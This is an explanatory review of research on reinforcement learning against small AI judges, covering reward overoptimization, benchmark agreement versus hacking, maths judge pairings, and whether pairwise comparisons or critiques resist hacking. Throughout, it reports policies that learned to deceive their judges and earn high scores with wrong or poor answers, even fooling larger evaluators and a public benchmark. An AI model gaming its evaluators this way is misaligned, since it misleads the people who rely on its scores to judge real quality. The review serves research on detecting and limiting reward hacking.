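Longer reasoning is worth the extra computation mainly for questions that require it. *Reward Reasoning Model* trained judges with and without reasoning on the same data. At 7 billion parameters, reasoning raised accuracy on RewardBench's maths and coding pairs from 79.5% to 90.0%, but lowered it on safety from 85.5% to 80.7%. Across the whole benchmark, reasoning added 2.0 points, while switching to a 32-billion-parameter judge without reasoning added 10.2. To judge two 800-token answers, the larger model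 needs as many operations as the smaller one would if it wrote about 6,400 tokens of reasoning.

Sampling more answers from the policy may be better than comparing every pair in a small group. In *ArenaRL*, a seeded knockout among 16 answers took 30 comparisons and led to a win rate of 41.8%, while comparing all pairs among eight answers took 28 comparisons and led to a win rate of 32.9%. The larger group also doubles the policy's computation. With the 4-billion-parameter judge and 7-billion-parameter policy from the earlier calculation, total computation would rise by about 36%, from 11.6 × 10^14 to 15.8 × 10^14 operations. If the same judge could reliably rate the 16 answers instead of comparing them, judging would take only 1.3 × 10^14 operations, and the policy would account for most of the computation.

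## What happens when a model is trained against a small judge?

A model trained against a small judge usually learns to earn higher scores, but its answers may stop improving or get worse. This has happened even with judges that agreed closely with a much larger model on a fixed test. Larger judges usually delay or limit reward hacking, but no small judge has reliably prevented it. It is still unclear whether comparisons are harder to hack than ratings, and in the most direct test they were easier to hack.

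### Why test accuracy may not carry over

A benchmark tests a judge on answers collected in advance. In reinforcement learning, training keeps changing the policy's answers in whatever direction raises the reward. A wrong answer that the judge accepts gets the same reward as a correct one.

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The table shows which answers the judge would reward on an easy question that the policy gets right 80% of the time and on a hard question that the policy gets right 2% of the time.

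| | Easy question | Hard question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and accepted | 76% | 1.9% |
| Wrong and accepted | 2% | 9.8% |
| Judge's accuracy | 94% | 90% |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 97% | 16% |

The judge is at least 90% accurate on both questions, yet five out of six answers it accepts on the hard question are wrong. Training makes the policy write more of the kind of wrong answer that the judge accepts, which raises the judge's error rate above 10%.

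A trick that fools a judge on one question may also work on many others. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When they repeated the training with a fifth of the problems, the model rewarded using an answer key did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. This gap grew much less when the judge provided the reward. The researchers suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on all kinds of questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each question.

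### The rise and fall of the true score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "true" scores. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then used each small model to train a policy with 1.2 billion parameters.

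The small model's score kept rising during training, but the true score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one, the true score approximately followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and is back at its starting level when d is about 2.7 times as large. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the peak is 1.8 and comes at d = 4.5. With β = 0.3, the peak is 3.1 and comes at d = 10.3.

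In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β but almost the same α. They therefore allowed more training and a better policy before the decline, but the formula predicts an eventual decline for any β above zero. A penalty for drifting from the original policy had much the same effect as stopping early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers found a similar rise and fall when they trained policies directly on preferences, without a reward model.

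### Qwen judges that imitate a larger model

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar experiment with small open judges:

1. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored answers from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples.
2. Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to predict these scores directly. Reasoning judges with up to 8 billion parameters first learned to imitate the larger model's written reasoning. They then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 minus the squared error divided by 81.
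3. The researchers used these judges to train three policies with GRPO: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The reward was the judge's expected score.
4. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

The judges looked good on a fixed test. Before this training, the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.417 when it didn't reason. Training raised it to 0.878. Rubrics written by the larger model raised agreement to 0.609 for the untrained judge and 0.897 for the trained one.

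But every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most of them eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores generally peaked higher and fell later, as in the work by Gao and colleagues, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the decline. Rubrics and a penalty for drifting from the original policy didn't prevent it either.

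The next table compares agreement on the fixed test with what happened in training.

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Result of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 0.878 | Reward hacking |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Reward hacking |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned without imitation | 0.851 | Reward hacking |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without imitation | 0.860 | Reward hacking |
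| 4 billion, imitated reasoning | 0.859 | High scores from gpt-oss-120b |
| 8 billion, imitated reasoning | 0.893 | High scores from gpt-oss-120b |

A judge's agreement on the fixed test didn't predict whether policies trained against it would hack it. The 4-billion-parameter judge that imitated the larger model's reasoning had the same agreement, to within 0.001, as the 8-billion-parameter judge that learned to reason without imitation. Policies trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge scored high with gpt-oss-120b, while those trained against the 8-billion-parameter judge scored high only with that judge. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but policies trained against it still hacked it.

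Longer reasoning helped on both measures. Judges with 8 billion parameters reached an agreement of 0.799 when they imitated short reasoning averaging 43 tokens, 0.860 with about 200 tokens, and 0.893 with about 980. Policies trained with the short-reasoning judge hacked it more severely than those trained with the medium one, and policies trained with the longest-reasoning judge scored highest.

### High scores without good answers

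The researchers read the answers and found that the policies had learned to deceive the judge instead of doing the task. The deception also worked on gpt-oss-120b, even after several changes to its instructions, so that model's high scores didn't mean that the policies wrote well. One Llama policy used the same approach in all of the more than 100 answers that the researchers checked.

The deception also worked on a different judge in a public benchmark. The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compared answers in pairs. This put it above much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5. Someone who had checked the policy only with larger judges would have concluded that training had worked very well.

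The experiment therefore doesn't show that reasoning judges are safe to train against. A policy that exploits a weak judge's faults gets low scores from a stronger one, which makes the problem visible. A judge that closely imitates the stronger model may share its faults, so the policy can learn to fool both. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, didn't produce policies that fooled both. Their scores from the stronger model peaked higher than those of policies trained against the non-reasoning judge of the same size, and then declined less severely.

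Reasoning judges also doubled the hardware needed for training. The researchers used 32 graphics processors to train a policy and another 32 to run its judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or nearly 7,700 processor-hours. Pairwise judging took about six times as long on the same hardware, so 1,200 steps would take about a month. The researchers therefore ran only a small experiment with comparisons.

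### Twelve pairings on school maths

Maths is a cleaner test because solutions can be checked against an answer key, which a model can't persuade to give a high score. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths problems. The 12 pairings of policy and judge used open judge models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge received a problem and a solution, but no reference answer, and assessed whether the final answer was correct. The reward came from the judge's probabilities for "yes" and "no".

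Wang also measured how deeply each policy fooled its judge. If f₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted at the start and f is the share it accepted later, the fooled fraction is

(f − f₀) / (1 − f₀).

It is 0 if the judge is no easier to fool than before, and 1 if it accepts every wrong answer. The table shows the results for the smaller policy after 150 steps, with the fooled fraction averaged over the last 50 steps. The policy started with an accuracy of 33% on new problems.

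| Judge | Judge's AUROC at the start | Policy's final accuracy | Fooled fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 9% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.844 | 25% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.885 | 33% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.762 | 11% | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.842 | 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.759 | 2% | 0.99 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.829 | 21% | 0.85 |

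Training with the smallest Qwen judge reduced the policy's accuracy from 33% to 9%, while the judge's acceptance rate rose from 68% to nearly 100%. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, accuracy stayed flat. Across all 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUROC at the start were fooled less (Spearman correlation of −0.69), though the uncertainty range is wide, from −0.94 to −0.14.

Within each family, the larger judge was harder to fool, but size was a poor predictor across families. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. Starting AUROC doesn't fully explain these differences either, since it was nearly the same for the Llama and OLMo judges. Both policies were Qwen models, so the Qwen judge may have had an advantage in judging their answers.

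Most of the wrong answers that fooled the judges were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake in them. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, accepted a solution in which the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Even the best judge didn't clearly improve either policy. To test whether the judges were the cause, Wang repeated the training with an answer key as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points, so the 7-billion-parameter judge was probably why its accuracy had stayed at 61% in the earlier training. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so we can't infer much about the judge from its flat result.

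Accuracy during training can also be a misleading measure of progress. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's randomly sampled answers were 23 points more accurate, but its most probable answers were only 3.5 points more accurate, a gain that could be due to chance. The policy had mainly learned to give its usual answer more consistently.

These policies are tiny by current standards, and the judges gave yes-or-no verdicts without reasoning. Each pairing had only two to four runs, and the pairings shared policies and judges, so the true uncertainty in the correlation is larger than the reported margin. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the judge's ability from the effect of the gap in ability between judge and policy. Reward hacking can happen quickly with weak judges, but the experiment doesn't show how quickly it would happen with a stronger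 policy or a judge that reasons.

### Would another judge notice?

A second judge might catch wrong answers that the first one accepts, but the evidence is mixed. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about school maths problems. The 4-billion-parameter model had to answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. It accepted 72% of its own answers before training and 94% afterwards, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

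The difference between the share of answers accepted and the share that are correct is

(1 − a)f − am,

where a is the policy's accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The difference can't exceed 1 − a, so a policy that is usually right has less room for hacking. When the same model could reason step by step, its starting accuracy was 84% and the difference after training was only 9 points.

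Other judges were also more likely to accept the model's wrong answers after training. The rate rose from 57% to 77% for Qwen3-14B, from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B. A panel that required judges from all three families to agree still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. Wang found a weaker effect on other judges. Wrong answers that fooled the smallest Qwen judge rarely fooled a Llama judge, though those that fooled the two larger Qwen judges sometimes did.

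Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when its instructions told it to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's. Committing first works only if the judge can solve most of the problems itself, in which case its answers could serve as the answer key. It is hard to see how the method would apply to essays or advice, which have no single correct answer.

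### Accuracy isn't enough for learning

A judge can also fail in training without being hacked, if its rewards barely distinguish between the policy's answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow when the rewards for one prompt have a low variance, however accurately they rank the answers. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows in proportion to

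variance^(−1/3),

so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum.

An experiment tested the idea on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the true score. Reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. The experiment also included a constructed reward that ranked every answer perfectly but narrowed the gaps between scores.

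| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfect ranking improved the policy more slowly than less accurate rewards did. After one pass through the data, the increase in the true score correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, because the researchers deliberately included a perfect ranking with low variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

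The reward model in the third row of the table shows how a benchmark can mislead. It was the most accurate of the trained models on other models' answers, which benchmarks usually contain, but the least accurate on the answers it would have to judge in training. Razin and colleagues found that training with such models works poorly and tends to cause reward hacking. Malik and colleagues found that training can also go much worse if the reward model and the policy come from different model families, even if the reward model has a high benchmark score.

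GRPO rescales scores within each group, which solves this problem if the judge compresses its scores evenly, but not if answers tie. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes a safety judge that could only call an answer appropriate or inappropriate. If each of eight answers independently has a 90% chance of being called appropriate, all eight get the same label in 43% of groups, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. The researchers used pairwise comparisons to separate such answers. Expected scores might have done the same with less compute.

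For training to work well, a judge must put the policy's answers in the right order as well as separate their scores clearly. In another experiment by Razin and colleagues, training against the reward model with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was too inaccurate for the true score to improve as much.

### Giving the judge the solution

A judge can be more accurate during training if it sees information that the policy doesn't. In *Gained in Translation*, Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve maths problems in 18 languages. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, saw a reference solution in English and compared every pair of answers in a group. An answer's reward was its share of wins, plus up to one point each for a correct final answer, the right format and the right language.

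The reference solution helped the judge in some cases but not all:

| Pair of answers | Judge's accuracy with reference | Without reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good reasoning and correct answer, against bad reasoning and wrong answer | 85.8% | 76.4% |
| Good against bad reasoning, both answers correct | 77.2% | 81.1% |
| Good against bad reasoning, both answers wrong | 59.9% | 46.5% |

The last row matters most early in training, when the policy may get every answer in a group wrong. Without the reference, the judge did worse than guessing on those pairs. The judge's preferences also had fewer cycles with the reference.

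Adding the judge to the automatic checks raised average accuracy from 57.8% to 61.9%. All of the gain was in maths, and accuracy fell slightly on the two tests of other subjects. Giving the judge the reference affected training results less than it affected the judge's own accuracy. In a separate comparison, policies averaged 64.6% when the judge was given the reference and 63.5% when it wasn't.

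These results don't show that pairwise judging prevents hacking. The policy earned a full point for a correct answer, which limited what it could gain by fooling the judge, and no version of the experiment used ratings instead. The judge was also a commercial model. In the HIPPO experiments, which used a small open judge, comparisons with a reference solution did slightly worse than using no judge.

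### Do comparisons protect against hacking?

Showing a judge two answers instead of one might make it harder to fool, because a correct solution could expose the error in a wrong one. But when both answers are wrong, the judge still has to reward one, and it may choose the more persuasive answer.

Liu and colleagues tested pairwise judges based on Qwen3-8B. The next table shows how often they chose the same answer as gpt-oss-120b.

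| Judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before special training | 79.8% | 85.0% |
| After special training | 90.0% | 94.8% |

The Llama policy hacked the non-reasoning judge despite the judge's 90.0% accuracy. With the reasoning judge, the policy again learned to deceive larger models, and it did even better on Arena-Hard than the policy trained with ratings. Training with comparisons didn't prevent hacking, but the experiment doesn't show whether it made hacking faster or slower, because the researchers used scores to measure policies in one format and win rates against GPT-4o in the other.

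Kenton and colleagues ran the most direct test. In the ordinary version, the judge saw one maths solution and voted seven times on whether its final answer was correct. In the pairwise version, it saw two solutions and chose the better one, which earned a reward of 1 while the other earned 0. The researchers gave both versions the same total number of judgments and checked the policy's accuracy with an answer key. The policy hacked the pairwise judge faster. According to the researchers, comparisons trained the policy more efficiently towards the judge's preferences, which depended on things other than correctness.

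This was a preliminary experiment with one kind of task and a commercial judge. Maths may also be unusually poorly suited to comparisons, because an answer is either right or wrong and a judge can check it without seeing another. A second answer might help more when judging essays.

Experiments with images and video suggest the opposite. *ReinDriveGen* (2026), which trained a model to generate driving scenes, found that ratings sometimes led to visible hacking, while comparisons consistently produced more realistic vehicles. But the pairwise reward model was also more accurate, so the format may not have been the cause. In *You Only Judge Once* (2026), two of four training runs with a reward model that scored one answer at a time ended in hacking. One of the resulting models answered everything with repeated exclamation marks. The four runs used different settings, so they show that such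 training can be unstable, but not that the format caused the hacking.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) includes a better control. The researchers converted one image reward model's ratings into win rates, so that an image "won" against every lower-scoring image in its group. The reward model never compared two images, yet the conversion greatly reduced a form of hacking in which the images became darker and darker. The benefit therefore came from how the program used the scores, not from showing the judge two images.

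This may be because win rates limit extreme rewards. If four answers score 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and 9.0, GRPO gives the last one an advantage of 1.73 and the other three between −0.62 and −0.53. With win rates, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so an answer that gets an extreme score by exploiting the judge gains less from it. But win rates also exaggerate the differences among the first three, which may be noise.

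No published experiment tests whether pairwise judging by itself helps prevent a policy from hacking a small open judge of text. HIPPO's gains and the tournament results show that training on comparisons can produce better policies in some settings, but a better final score doesn't show how long a judge would stay reliable if training continued. A proper test would use the same judge and the same number of judgments for comparisons and ratings, include a version that converts the ratings to win rates, and evaluate the policies with an answer key or human readers.

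Kenton and colleagues had more success when the second text was a critique instead of a rival answer. The policy took turns writing solutions and criticising them, and the judge read both before deciding. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the ordinary judge and 77.3% for an answer key, and it held up much better as training continued. The researchers had to limit the length of the critiques because the judge favoured long ones, and without a limit the critic learned to win almost every time by writing more.
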